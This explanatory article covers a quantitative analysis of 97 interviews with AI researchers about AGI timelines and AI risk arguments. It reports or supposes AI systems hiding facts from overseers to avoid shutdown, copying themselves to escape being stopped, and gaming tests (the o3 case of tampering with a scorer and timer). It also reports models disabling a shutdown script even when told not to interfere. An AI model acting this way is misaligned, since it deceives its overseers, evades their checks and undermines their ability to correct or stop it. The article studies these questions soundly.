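# Maheen Shermohammed's quantitative analysis of 97 interviews with AI researchers

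## How the 97 interviews were held and turned into data

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford University, interviewed 97 artificial intelligence (AI) researchers. Gates asked what they expected from AI over the coming decades and presented two arguments that very capable systems could be dangerous. Maheen Shermohammed then used the transcripts to count how many people gave each kind of answer and to analyze which answers went together and whether answers were related to a person's field or seniority. The results appeared in a long web report with many graphs. Shermohammed's summary post, "Interviews with 97 AI Researchers", is dated 2 February 2023 in Gates's list of posts on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement.

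Gates held all the interviews. Zi Cheng (Sam) Huang then read the transcripts and attached most of the tags, short labels that let an analyst count similar answers. Shermohammed did the analysis and the writing with some help from Gates. In *Retrospective on the AI Safety Field Building Hub*, an account of the short-lived organization that produced the analysis, Gates (2023) writes that the project's overall goal was to get machine-learning researchers more interested in AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. Gates therefore wanted people to find the arguments convincing.

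### Who took part

Of the 97 participants, 92 had submitted papers in 2021 to NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine-learning conferences. The other five were recommended. Gates (2022), in *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, describes these five as people whose opinions about safety would be particularly useful to hear, generally senior researchers at specific organizations. Shermohammed pooled interviews from two projects. One was an academic study of 86 conference authors, run under a university ethics board. The other was a set of 11 interviews with the remaining six conference authors and the five recommended participants, all of whom agreed beforehand that Gates could publish anonymized transcripts.

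Of the 97 interviewees, 87 (90%) were men. Shermohammed estimated age by adding 22 to the years since a person's first degree, which gave a mean of 31 and a range from 19 to 56. PhD students were the largest group, at 38, and only three people were full professors. Sixty-six people (68%) worked only in academia and 21 only in industry; the rest worked in both or at research institutes. Fifty-seven worked in the United States, though only 27 had studied there as undergraduates. Gates told a Stanford audience that this mix was about what one would expect from the people who work in the field.

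*Interviews*, the project's archived web page, describes the 92 conference authors as "randomly selected", but only the invitations can have been random. In a comment on the forum LessWrong, Gates recalled that the response rate for the conference sample was usually below 5%. If the rate stayed below 5% throughout, the 92 interviews would have required more than 1,800 invitations. Gates thought the low response rate had tilted the sample towards friendly, sociable people who had time and who liked talking about their work, wanted to help, or wanted the money. Participants were paid, and Gates offered more to the batch of 11 than to the other 86.

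The wording of the invitation somewhat limits the bias from the low response rate. It resembled an ordinary academic survey request and did not mention AI safety, although its sample questions asked about the largest benefits and risks of AI. In a seminar talk on the interim results, Gates (2022) explained that the invitation left out the risks from advanced AI to avoid biasing the sample. An email announcing a study of AI catastrophe would probably have drawn people who already had strong views on it. The researchers who replied probably differed from those who did not more in temperament and free time than in beliefs about risk. Temperament may still matter, since a sociable person could be quicker to agree with an interviewer, but the report does not compare the two groups.

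The timing of the interviews also matters. The 86 interviews in the academic study ran from 2 February to 4 March 2022, just before a burst of new AI systems that spring, including the image generator DALL-E 2 and DeepMind's multi-purpose model Gato. Russia invaded Ukraine during those weeks. Several researchers mentioned the war, and Gates suspected it had made some of them more inclined to see the world as unstable.

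### One interview in order

The interviews took place over Zoom and lasted 40 to 60 minutes. *Interview with cvgig* (2022), a transcript from the batch of 11, follows the whole developed script. The interviewee was a computational neuroscientist, someone who studies the brain with mathematical models.

Gates began with easy questions about which area of AI the researchers worked in, what most excited and worried them about AI, and what the world would look like at least fifty years from now. Gates then gave "a bit of a spiel" about a system with the cognitive abilities to replace all current human jobs, so that there might be a CEO AI or a scientist AI. Gates described the progress from 2012, when the image-recognition network AlexNet set off the deep-learning boom, to the language model GPT-3, and asked the researchers to imagine money, talent, algorithms and hardware all continuing to improve,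 perhaps with a change of paradigm. Gates then asked whether such systems would ever exist and, if so, when. Shermohammed labels them "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) and concedes that the label is imprecise.

The neuroscientist thought current methods were very unlikely to get there and that it would take fifty or more years. Gates asked whether that meant a hundred years or a thousand, then raised the view that scaling up existing systems might be enough.

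Gates next brought up the CEO AI and imagined telling it to maximize profit while trying not to run out of money, exploit people or cause side effects. Gates explained that this is difficult because nobody is yet good at translating human values into mathematical goals that a machine can optimize. Gates then made the alignment argument that "highly intelligent systems will fail to optimize exactly what their designers intended ...", adding that "this is dangerous". The neuroscientist agreed completely.

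For the second argument, Gates added a safety rule to the same story. People must approve each of the CEO AI's big plans on the basis of a one-page memo. Some facts, if included in the memo, would lead them to shut the system down, which would reduce profit. A system built only to pursue profit would then have a reason to leave those facts out, even though nobody had programmed it to protect itself. The instrumental argument was that "highly intelligent systems will have an incentive to behave in ways" meant "to ensure that they are not shut off or limited in pursuing their goals". Like the first argument, it ended with the claim that this is dangerous.

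Both arguments combine a prediction with a judgment, and a person can accept one without the other. When Gates presented the instrumental argument to the seminar audience, one listener typed that the incentive was real but the danger was uncertain. When validity is recorded as a single yes or no, a mixed answer like this has to be counted as one or the other.

Gates then asked some shorter questions: whether the interviewee had heard of AI safety, whether they had heard of AI alignment, what it would take for them to work on long-term risks from AI, and whether they had changed their mind about anything during the interview. The neuroscientist had heard of AI safety but not AI alignment, and had not particularly changed their mind. To work on long-term risks, they would want evidence that the danger was near or that their own work contributed to it. In some conversations Gates also asked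 about policy, the public's view of AI, or what colleagues ought to believe.

On the first day of the academic study, Gates (2022), in *Interview with David Duvenaud*, used an earlier four-part version of this script that began with the motives behind a person's research. Duvenaud, a machine-learning professor, gave an estimate for AGI and talked at length about safety, but Gates presented neither argument to him.

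Gates argued with the researchers as well as asking them questions. *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment*, Gates's companion piece to the report, describes the core of each conversation as presenting reasons for concern and then discussing them. The seminar talk gives examples. When researchers said that people could physically stop a dangerous system, Gates often replied that a system reasoning at human level might foresee this and copy itself to the internet. When they said that human creativity was beyond any machine, Gates answered that evolution had produced humans and that engineers are in many ways more efficient than evolution. Gates also steered people away from discussing consciousness, on the grounds that the danger does not depend on it.

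An opinion pollster would avoid all of this, because respondents tend to drift towards the interviewer's view. Gates was well aware of the effect, comparing the interviews to therapy and judging that the relationship between the two people affects openness independently of how strong the arguments are. So a "valid" in Shermohammed's data means that someone agreed at some point while talking with a friendly, well-informed advocate. It is weak evidence of what that person thought before the interview, and many of the interviewees had hardly thought about the subject before.

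### From speech to table

Assistants cleaned up the transcripts. Huang then tagged them in MAXQDA, a program for labelling passages of text, and Gates helped and sometimes made corrections. The team had no fixed list of definitions. Shermohammed writes that they developed the tags "arbitrarily" to capture common themes, and she refers readers to a separate document that shows what each tag means through the quotations filed under it.

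One person's answers to the same question could receive several tags, even contradictory ones. Someone might say early on that AGI will never happen and half an hour later say it will take two hundred years. Most of the report's graphs keep every tag, so a person can appear in more than one bar. But Shermohammed needed a single value per person to compare groups. Gates reviewed the answers about AI safety and AI alignment and manually coded whether each participant had heard of the term, which was possible for 96 of the 97. For the two arguments, Shermohammed counted anyone who called an argument valid at any point as finding it valid, and everyone else who responded as not finding it valid.

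This ever-valid rule counts anyone who gave both answers as a yes, whether they objected first and later agreed or agreed first and later changed their mind. It groups people who only ever said "I'm not sure" with those who rejected the argument. At some point in the conversation 58 people called the alignment argument invalid, yet only 40 ended up outside the "valid" group, so at least 18 of the 55 people inside it had also rejected the argument (a computed figure). Using each person's last answer would have better reflected their view at the end of the discussion. A separate "mixed" group, which Shermohammed uses in one graph about AGI, would have shown the hesitation.

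Several other variables lean the same way, as the coding for the correlations makes plain. Where there was no answer, the value stays missing.

| Variable | Counts as 1 | Counts as 0 |
|---|---|---|
| AGI will happen | "will happen" at any point | only "won't happen" |
| Alignment argument valid | "valid" at any point | any other response |
| Instrumental argument valid | "valid" at any point | any other response |
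| Both arguments valid | 1 on both | a response to both, but not 1 on both |
| Would work on alignment research | already does, or showed conditional interest | "no", or works on near-term safety only |
| Changed mind in the interview | yes | no, or ambiguous |

Twenty-one people had more than one time tag for AGI. So when comparing fields, Shermohammed put anyone who had ever given a very wide range under "wide range" and otherwise used the soonest date the person had mentioned.

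The analysis records research area in two ways. The stated field comes from what participants said in the interview when Gates asked what they worked on. The profile field comes from their websites and the interests on their Google Scholar pages, and is available for 95 people. A person can belong to several fields in either version. The two versions do not match closely, and some of their categories differ. The stated fields separate long-term safety research, aimed at advanced systems, from near-term work on topics such as privacy and fairness, while the profile fields put both under one heading.

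Shermohammed trusts the profile field more, partly because the data were more regular and the tagger had more practice by then. There is also a statistical reason. If responses to both arguments reflect a similar attitude, then researchers in fields where one argument is often rejected should tend to reject the other too, and a better grouping should show a stronger correlation. The correlation was 0.55 for profile fields and 0.43 for stated fields, a difference Shermohammed describes as "much higher" in one place and "a bit stronger" in another. With only about a dozen fields on each side, that gap could easily be chance, so the practical reasons for preferring the profile field are better than the statistical one.

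In an invented example, a PhD student in computer vision hears the alignment argument and says, "We'd catch that in testing." Huang tags the passage as "invalid" and adds a tag for the reason, that people will test the systems. Gates then asks what happens if the system behaves well only during the tests. The student replies, "Okay, then I suppose it's a real problem," and Huang tags that passage as "valid". The student is counted under testing in the graph of reasons for rejecting the argument, and also among the vision researchers who accept it in the comparison of fields. If the hour runs out before Gates reaches the instrumental argument, the student is left out of the combined measure.

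### Skipped questions and unchecked tags

Shermohammed names two large weaknesses. One is that not every researcher got every question. Gates added some as the study went on, dropped others, and skipped some after judging the participant's interest.

This had little effect on the core of the interview, where 96 people responded on AGI, 95 on the alignment argument and 91 on the instrumental argument. Only 55 have a response on whether they would work on alignment research, because Gates tended not to ask people who thought AGI would never come or who rejected the arguments, so as not to frustrate them. That response is missing for 68% of people who did not accept the alignment argument and 33% of those who did. The 58 responses on changing one's mind are also skewed, since Gates tended not to ask people who seemed very unlikely to have changed theirs, especially if they seemed annoyed. The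 percentages for these two questions are probably higher than they would have been if all 97 people had answered.

The other weakness is the tagging, which Shermohammed calls "somewhat haphazard". Gates did not double-check all of Huang's tags, and Huang could see the rest of a transcript while judging any one answer. Random tagging errors would mostly add noise and pull correlations towards zero, but seeing the other answers can inflate correlations. A tagger who has just read someone dismissing AGI may interpret that person's next vague remark as another dismissal, which makes the two answers look more closely linked than they were.

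The transcripts leave a lot of room for judgment. When asked about the instrumental argument, the neuroscientist replied that it depends on the goal one selects for the system, that simple goals produce bad results at large scale, and that they certainly wouldn't build such a thing. A reader could interpret this as agreement that the danger is real, or as the common objection that designers will not set the goal that way.

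A second tagger who couldn't see Huang's tags would have made it possible to measure this uncertainty. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which compares how often two taggers agree with how often they would agree by chance. Suppose two taggers each sort the same 100 answers into valid and not valid, with half in each group, and agree on 80. Chance alone would produce agreement on about 50, so they agreed on 30 of the remaining 50, for a kappa of 0.6. This check would also have shown which tags could be applied consistently, though two people can agree because they share the same mistaken reading. It could still be done with the 83 of 97 transcripts that Gates eventually released, and the report includes an open invitation to tag them more systematically.

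### Reading the correlations

To relate answers to each other and to personal traits, Shermohammed mainly used Spearman's rho, a number from -1 to 1 that measures how closely the order of people on one variable follows their order on another. One ranks everybody on the first variable, ranks them again on the second, and correlates the two sets of ranks. Without ties this comes to

rho = 1 - 6Σd² / (n(n² - 1)),

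where d is the difference between a person's two ranks and n is the number of people. Identical orders give 1 and reversed orders give -1.

Using ranks reduces the influence of extreme values. The median participant had an h-index of 8, meaning eight papers with at least eight citations each, while one person, not primarily an AI researcher, had an h-index above 200, which a ranking treats only as the highest value. The best university has rank 1 and the most senior jobs are level 1, so a negative rho with either variable means that people at better universities or in more senior posts tended to have higher values on the other variable.

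Most of the answers are yes or no, so there are many ties, and rho between two such answers is effectively a comparison of percentages. In an invented group of 100 researchers, 50 have heard of AI safety and 50 have not. If 30 of the first 50 and 20 of the second 50 accept an argument, rho is 0.2. A rho that looks small can therefore reflect a gap between 60% and 40%.

The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as this if there were no real relation. In the invented group it is just under 0.05, the usual threshold. It is not the probability that the relation is due to chance, and it does not account for who answered the email or how the tagger read a vague reply. A low p-value is also weaker evidence when many pairs of variables are tested, since about five in every 100 unrelated pairs will fall below 0.05 by chance. Shermohammed tested many pairs without correcting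 for this, and warns that it "wouldn't really be fair to call them significant".

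## What the researchers said about advanced AI and its risks

Most of the 97 researchers thought AGI would come eventually, but few expected it soon. At some point, 73 (75%) said it would happen and 30 said it wouldn't. Nine said both, so 64 said only that it would, 21 said only that it wouldn't, and three said neither (computed figures).

### Timelines for AGI

Among the people who said AGI would happen, Shermohammed reports that 32% expected it within 50 years, 40% in 50 to 200 years and 18% in more than 200 years, while 28% gave a very wide range. The figures add up to 118% because some people gave more than one estimate. She doesn't give head counts for these percentages, but readers can work them out from her table of how many people gave each combination of answers. For example, 23 people gave the within-50-years estimate. Of these, 16 gave only that estimate, and seven also gave another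 answer, such as a wide range, a later date or, in two cases, a statement that AGI would never happen.

| Answer | People | Share of the 72 with an estimate | Share of all 97 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 50 years | 23 | 32% | 24% |
| 50 to 200 years | 29 | 40% | 30% |
| More than 200 years | 13 | 18% | 13% |
| Very wide range | 20 | 28% | 21% |
| Only "won't happen" | 21 | – | 22% |
| No estimate and no "won't happen" | 4 | – | 4% |

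All the counts except the 21 and the 4 are computed, and people who gave several estimates appear in several rows. The published percentages fit a base of 72, the number of people who gave any estimate, rather than the 73 who said AGI would happen. With a base of 73, the wide-range figure would round to 27%. One person evidently said AGI would happen but didn't estimate when.

Only 24% of the whole sample ever mentioned a date within 50 years for AGI, and only 16% gave that estimate and no other. It would therefore be wrong to quote the report as showing that a third of all the researchers expected AGI that soon. The category is also so broad that someone who expected AGI in 2027 and someone who expected it in 2070 received the same tag.

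The most common reason for saying "never" was that the researcher could not see AGI arising from current progress in AI. Shermohammed and Gates add that some interviewees did not know how far existing systems had come. Nine of the 30 people who said "never" also gave an estimate. Shermohammed and Gates checked four of these nine transcripts and found that the estimate came later in the conversation, which suggests that the person had reconsidered. But some of these revisions may have been small, since four of the nine estimates were for more than 200 years, which for most practical purposes is about the same as never.

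Questionnaire surveys of AI researchers seem to give much earlier dates. In the seminar talk, Gates cited a 2016 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, in which 352 researchers estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would exist, defined as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median date for a 50% chance was about 45 years away. Grace's research group, AI Impacts, repeated the survey in 2022, when the date for a 50% chance was 2060, and in 2023, when it was 2047 among 2,778 respondents. The typical questionnaire answer in 2022 was therefore less than 40 years away, at a time when three quarters of Gates's interviewees never mentioned a date within 50 years.

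Much of this gap probably comes from the wording. AI Impacts asked another group of respondents when all occupations would be fully automatable. The date for a 50% chance was 2164 in the 2022 survey and 2116 in the 2023 survey, though one would expect an answer similar to the one about tasks, since occupations are made up of tasks. Gates asked about systems that could replace all current human jobs, which is closer to the question about occupations. The 2022 date falls within the interviewees' most common estimate, 50 to 200 years, so the two groups roughly agree on this comparison.

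The question formats also differ. AI Impacts asked for either the chance of AGI by a given year or the year by which the chance would reach a given level, then combined the answers into one curve. Gates asked whether AGI would ever happen and, if so, when, and Huang sorted the replies into four broad ranges. A researcher might think there is a 50% chance of AGI by 2060 and a 20% chance that it never happens. In a questionnaire, both numbers would count. In an interview, the same person might say "maybe forty years" or "who knows, it could be any time", and those two answers would get different tags.

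Opinion also moved quickly after the interviews, and the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence became 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Gates's figures are therefore best read as a record of what researchers thought in early 2022. Doubts about existing methods lasted longer. In a survey published in 2025 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of 475 respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. The main reason interviewees gave for answering "never" was similar, although a person can doubt current methods and still expect better ones within a few decades.

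### Responses to the two arguments

Shermohammed describes the participants as "pretty split" on both arguments, and the counts support this. The last two rows and the percentages are computed.

| | Alignment argument | Instrumental argument |
|---|---|---|
| People who responded | 95 | 91 |
| Called it valid at some point | 55 (58%) | 55 (60%) |
| Called it invalid at some point | 58 (61%) | 51 (56%) |
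| Did both | at least 18 | at least 15 |
| Called it valid and never invalid | at most 37 (39%) | at most 40 (44%) |

The true overlaps may be larger than these minimums, because some people only said that they were unsure and so belong to neither count.

Shermohammed counted anyone who ever called the alignment argument valid as accepting it, and by that rule 58% of those who responded accepted it. Under the opposite rule, which counts anyone who ever called it invalid as rejecting it, 61% would have rejected it. Since the same transcripts can produce either majority, neither means very much. It is safer to say that at most 39% accepted the argument without ever calling it invalid, at most 42% rejected it without ever calling it valid, and a fifth or more went back and forth.

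How to count these undecided people depends on what happened in each conversation. If a researcher raised an objection, heard Gates's answer and gave way, "valid" fairly records their final view. But someone may have accepted the prediction without accepting the danger, and the rule would still count that person as a yes. The word "exactly" makes such partial agreement easy, since hardly any complicated software does exactly what its designers intended.

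### Why people rejected them

Shermohammed lists five common reasons for rejecting the alignment argument:

- People will solve such problems in the normal course of developing AI. She warns that this tag covers a very mixed set of answers.
- Humans have alignment problems too, which puts a limit on how much worse AI could make things.
- People will test the systems and add safeguards before using them in the real world.
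- Designers will not choose an objective that causes the problem.
- Alignment does not have to be perfect.

Two objections to the instrumental argument stood out. One was that designers would not give a system a loss function (the quantity it learns to minimize) that created instrumental incentives. The other was that humans or other AI systems would oversee the system.

Lukas Trötzmüller later worked with Gates on an interactive web guide that pairs the most frequent objections with counterarguments, most of them taken from the interviews. Trötzmüller acknowledged reservations about the rigor of some of the guide's reasoning. In the seminar talk, Gates had also answered several of the objections.

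History supports the belief that people will fix problems as they arise, as Gates conceded, since humans have coped with their technologies so far. Trial and error works when people can switch off a faulty system, repair it and try again. A system that plans ahead and has a reason to avoid being switched off might prevent a second attempt, so the first very capable system would have to be right. This reply assumes the instrumental argument is correct. A researcher who rejects that argument has no reason to give up on trial and error, so the two arguments are less independent than they appear in the interview script.

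Another reply to the objection about testing doesn't need this assumption. Cold Takes' *AI safety seems hard to measure*, a blog essay, compares the tester to King Lear, who had to decide how much power to give his daughters before he gave up the throne. A system may truly behave well while people are in control, but nobody can cleanly test in advance whether it would still do so once it had the opportunity to take control. The essay adds that today's systems may be too limited for us to learn much from them about later ones with abilities closer to our own. Passing a test is therefore weaker evidence than the objection assumes, though neither point shows that advanced systems would behave badly.

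Gates used the example of a boat in the video game Coast Runners to answer the view that designers will simply choose a better objective. The designers wanted the boat to win races, but they trained it to score points. It found a corner where it could circle endlessly and collect bonus items as they reappeared, which earned more points than finishing the race. Gates argued that the difficulty grows as systems act in the real world, because human values are hard to write down, vary between people and cultures, and change over time. A skeptic can fairly answer that the boat's mistake was obvious and did no harm. The example shows that designers do choose bad objectives, but not whether they would fail to notice one that mattered.

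The comparison with humans is harder to dismiss. People pursue selfish and destructive goals all the time, and societies have courts, rivals and elections to contain them. But these institutions work partly because each person has limited powers. In laying out the case for extreme risk, Gates pointed out that an AI system could copy itself far more easily than a person can, buy more computing power and improve its own code. If that is right, misaligned AI could do more harm than misaligned humans have done. The objection is still strong for anyone who thinks that such powers would arrive slowly, or that other systems would have them too.

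Much of the disagreement over the instrumental argument is about whether an AI would have an incentive to avoid shutdown without being designed to have one. Researchers who said that nobody would design a system that way seem to have pictured a survival instinct that a programmer could leave out. Gates argued that no one has to put it in. The talk quotes Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, on a robot whose only job is to bring coffee: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Avoiding shutdown helps with almost any goal. Leaving out the incentive would mean building systems that do not plan towards goals, or that give real weight to being corrected, and the objection includes no method for doing either.

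The interview script already included a reply to the point about oversight, in the story of the CEO AI that leaves facts out of its memo. Human approval protects people only if those giving it have accurate information. The story does not cover oversight by other AI systems, which some interviewees had in mind. Those systems could in principle read more than a one-page memo.

### Other worries

When Gates asked early in the interview what worried them about AI, the interviewees mentioned biased algorithms, surveillance and privacy, manipulation through social media, military uses, and misuse by companies and states. Seventeen people later said that misuse was a bigger problem than misaligned AGI, and 11 said that AGI was less dangerous than other large risks facing humanity. Seven said they would need to know what kind of AGI it was before they could discuss its safety. Gates did not ask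 everyone about these comparisons, which came up in open discussion. Only 29 people have any tag of this kind, so more of the 97 might have agreed if asked.

Forty-one people answered a question about what they would like their colleagues to believe. The most common answer, given by 18 people, was that colleagues should care more about ethics or safety. Thirteen thought their colleagues should have better-informed opinions about AGI, 13 said that AI was overhyped, and 10 would change nothing. Of the 28 people who responded on policy, 11 said that policymakers don't know enough, which was the most common comment.

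AI Impacts has asked about the danger more directly in its surveys. Respondents divided 100% among possible long-run outcomes of high-level machine intelligence, from extremely good to "extremely bad" (such as human extinction). The median for extremely bad outcomes was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. In 2023, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, saw at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

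None of these numbers can be converted into Gates's "valid" and "invalid". A researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% might call the alignment argument valid because that chance is plainly dangerous, or invalid because things will probably turn out fine. So the interview figure of 58% and the questionnaire median of 5% could easily come from the same population.

Both kinds of study also depend on who chose to reply. The response rate was about 15% for the 2023 survey, well above the rate for Gates's invitations but still low. If 40% of respondents gave extinction-level outcomes at least a 10% chance, and researchers with this view were one and a half times as likely to respond as the others, the true share would be about 31%. If they were three times as likely, it would be about 18%. A bias that large seems improbable for an invitation that mentioned only progress in AI, but even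 then the worried group would not be negligible.

Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts is closer to the subject of Gates's interviews. Of these experts, 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the usual name for the idea behind the instrumental argument. Gates explained that idea to the interviewees before asking what they thought of it. People who answer a questionnaire that only asks for a probability may never have come across the reasoning.

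### Would they work on it?

The data include responses from 55 of the 97 interviewees on whether they would work on alignment research. Thirteen were interested under certain conditions and three already did such work, together 29% of the 55. Gates mostly asked the more receptive interviewees, and if none of the other 42 had been interested, the share of all 97 would be 16%. Both percentages are calculated from these counts.

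Researchers who accepted the alignment argument were about as likely to be interested in working on alignment as those who did not. Among the people with a usable answer to both questions, 12 of the 37 who had called the argument valid were interested or already working on it, compared with 4 of the 13 who had not, or about a third of each group (computed from Shermohammed's percentages). The 13 were probably unusually open-minded for people who rejected the argument, since Gates had chosen to ask them about working on alignment. Twenty-five researchers agreed at some point that the problem was real and dangerous but declined to work on it.

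Those who declined commonly said that the problem was not theirs to solve, because they had other priorities, interests, skills or jobs. Some felt they were too far from the forefront of research to be useful. Almost all of the 13 who were interested said they would need to learn more about the problem, or to have a more specific research question or better incentives. These are serious obstacles for a PhD student with a supervisor and a thesis topic, and a better argument about AGI would not remove them.

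Some researchers also said they would want to see examples of alignment problems or instrumental incentives in current systems before they took up the work. In 2022 Gates could offer them little more than cases like the racing boat. Evaluators have since found clearer examples in widely used models.

In June 2025 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported that OpenAI's model o3 had cheated in about 30% of its runs on a set of research-engineering tasks. One task was to make a program run faster. Instead, o3 found the correct answer that the scoring software had already computed, returned it, and interfered with the timing so that its program appeared fast. When METR asked o3 ten times whether the task's designers had intended this, it answered no every time. o3 behaved like the boat even though it could describe what its users wanted, which is evidence against the hope that a system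 that understands people's intentions will therefore follow them.

Evidence for the instrumental argument comes from Palisade Research, another nonprofit, which gave models simple mathematics problems and warned them that a script would shut down their computer before they had finished. In 2025 it reported that several leading models sometimes disabled the script to complete the task, up to 97% of the time in some versions of the test. Some did so even when explicitly instructed not to interfere. Nobody had given them a goal of surviving, which fits Gates's account of the incentive.

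The meaning of the Palisade result is less certain. Researchers at Google DeepMind examined an early version of the test and found that the models they tried stopped resisting once the prompt made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the problems. They interpreted the resistance as confusion about which instruction mattered more. AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* raises a broader objection, arguing that frontier models, having learned to imitate human text, behave in ways that do not fit the classic arguments for catastrophe. A researcher who asked Gates for examples in 2022 could now get some, though the evidence that systems exploit badly chosen objectives is stronger than the evidence that they resist being switched off. Someone who had said that testing would catch such problems could reply that testers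 found both behaviors.

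## How views differed by field, seniority and earlier exposure to safety ideas

Because the researchers were so divided on both arguments, Shermohammed looked for differences between the two sides in research area, standing, sector, earlier contact with AI safety, and whether they expected AGI at all. Her report gives many of these comparisons as correlations without head counts. When both variables are yes or no, however, the correlation and the group sizes often fit only one set of counts, so the counts can be calculated. Apart from the group sizes in the first table, most head counts in this section were calculated this way.

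### Field

Researchers in some fields rejected the arguments much more often than those in others. The table uses the profile field and the ever-valid rule, which counts people who were only unsure as rejecting the arguments.

| Profile field | People | Rejected the alignment argument | Rejected the instrumental argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 19 | 57% | 47% |
| Natural language processing (NLP) | 11 | 58% | 45% |
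| Mathematics or theory | 16 | 56% | 44% |
| Deep learning | 25 | 35% | 32% |
| Reinforcement learning | 19 | 30% | 42% |
| Near-term safety and related | 17 | 18% | 29% |
| Inference | 9 | 12% | 22% |

The group sizes are for the instrumental argument. In some fields, they differ by one or two for the alignment argument. Reinforcement learning means training a system through rewards, and "inference" presumably means statistical inference, which is drawing conclusions from data.

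The low rejection rates in near-term safety are unsurprising, because people who study privacy, robustness or fairness have already chosen to work on how AI goes wrong. The high rates among computer vision researchers fit with their other answers. Ten of the 21 vision researchers said AGI would never happen and gave no other answer, compared with 11 of the 73 people in other fields. When researchers are grouped by the field they stated, eight of 16 vision researchers had heard of AI safety, compared with 66 of 80 others. Vision researchers' greater doubt about AGI and lesser familiarity with AI safety could each help explain why they rejected the arguments.

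These percentages come from very few people. The 58% for NLP is seven of 12 people, and one different answer would have changed it by eight points. Its 95% confidence interval, the range of true shares reasonably compatible with the sample, runs from about 32% to 81%. For near-term safety, where three of 17 people rejected the alignment argument, the interval runs from about 6% to 41%. So even if the two fields differ, the size of the gap is very uncertain.

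The results also depend on whether one groups people by stated field or profile field. Of the 11 people who named deep learning when Gates asked what they worked on, 55% rejected the alignment argument, compared with 35% of the 26 people whose web pages mention it. Only five people named robotics as their field, of whom 20% rejected the alignment argument and 60% rejected the instrumental argument. Vision, near-term safety and reinforcement learning have similar rates under both definitions, which makes their results more believable than the rest.

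### University, citations, age and sector

Academics who accepted both the alignment argument and the instrumental argument tended to work at better-ranked universities (rho = -0.37, n = 67, p = 0.002). The correlation is negative because the best university has rank 1. University rank also correlated negatively with accepting the alignment argument (-0.28), accepting the instrumental argument (-0.24) and believing that AGI will happen (-0.27).

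Shermohammed also found that people who accepted both arguments had "notably higher" h-indices on average. In the companion piece, Gates concludes from the two results that top researchers were more sympathetic to the arguments.

The evidence for this is weaker than it seems. The university ranking is for the whole institution. Shermohammed also recorded each university's ranking in computer science, which should be a better guide to an AI researcher's standing, but her lists of results with p below 0.05 include no correlations with that ranking or with the h-index. With about 80 people, the lack of a listed h-index correlation means that the rank correlation between h-index and accepting both arguments was weaker than about 0.22. A few heavily cited people may have raised one group's average h-index without much affecting the rank correlation.

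If the university result is real, it may be because leading universities have more discussion of AI safety, or because their researchers are more comfortable debating hypothetical arguments with a Stanford postdoc. The data give little support to the first explanation, since the lists contain no link between university rank and having heard of AI alignment.

Age made little difference. Gates notes that people who rejected the arguments were perhaps a couple of years younger. People in more senior jobs, however, were more likely to have heard of AI alignment (rho = -0.27, where 1 is the most senior level). Those who had started their PhDs longer ago were slightly more likely to expect AGI (rho = 0.24).

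Academics and industry researchers barely differed in whether they accepted the arguments. Of the 68 academics who responded to both arguments, 44% accepted both. This was slightly higher than the share in industry, but the difference was well within the margin of error. Industry researchers gave somewhat shorter timelines for AGI, but Gates considers the effect too weak to support the usual claim that industry expects AGI soon and academia expects it late.

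A later set of interviews found a clearer split between researchers at leading AI companies and academics. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about AI systems that could take over AI research, for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Those at the companies mostly saw a clear path to such systems, while academics more often saw major obstacles and were more skeptical of explosive growth. Interviewees suggested that academic culture rewards skepticism and that strong believers leave universities for the companies. More skeptical interviewees added that companies answerable to investors have reasons to exaggerate.

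The two results are compatible. Field and colleagues compared academics with people at five companies building the most advanced models, whereas Shermohammed's industry group included anyone with a company job. Half of the 28 people with such jobs worked at firms with more than 50,000 employees. Field and colleagues also asked about the speed and path of progress, and people can differ on those without disagreeing about danger. They recruited ten of their 25 participants through referrals and professional contacts, so the difference they found between the two groups may partly reflect who was easy to reach.

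### Earlier exposure to safety ideas

Of the 97 researchers, 76% had heard of AI safety and 41% had heard of AI alignment. Both groups accepted the alignment argument more often than those who hadn't heard the terms.

| | Accepted the alignment argument |
|---|---|
| Had heard of AI safety | 46 of 73 (63%) |
| Had not heard of AI safety | 9 of 22 (41%) |
| Had heard of AI alignment | 25 of 39 (64%) |
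| Had not heard of AI alignment | 30 of 56 (54%) |

The difference for AI safety has a p-value of 0.07, and the difference for AI alignment is smaller. Responses to the instrumental argument show the same tendency. People who had heard of AI safety were also more willing to work on alignment. Of the 41 with a usable answer, 15 were interested or already doing it, compared with one of the ten who had not heard of AI safety. But people could agree without earlier exposure, since 30 of the 55 who accepted the alignment argument had never heard of AI alignment.

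The difference may arise because learning about the arguments persuades people, or because people who already find such concerns plausible are more likely to read about them. A researcher's field could also affect both exposure and views, since someone in reinforcement learning may encounter the term "alignment" at work and know from experience how badly a reward can go wrong. All 20 reinforcement-learning researchers had heard of AI safety, compared with 54 of the other 76 people.

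These explanations are hard to separate using the interviews, because Gates explained each argument to everyone before asking for an opinion. The comparison is between people who had just heard the ideas for the first time and people who had met them before. If hearing an argument once is enough to persuade many people, the gap will be small even when exposure has a large effect. The 54% acceptance rate among people new to alignment is consistent with that, though some of them may have just been agreeing with a friendly interviewer.

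In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field found a similar pattern among the experts he surveyed. The more familiar they were with instrumental convergence, the less they agreed that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated (r = -0.23). Of those who knew about scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than humans), 15% thought people could always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of those less familiar with it. Field suggests that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises.

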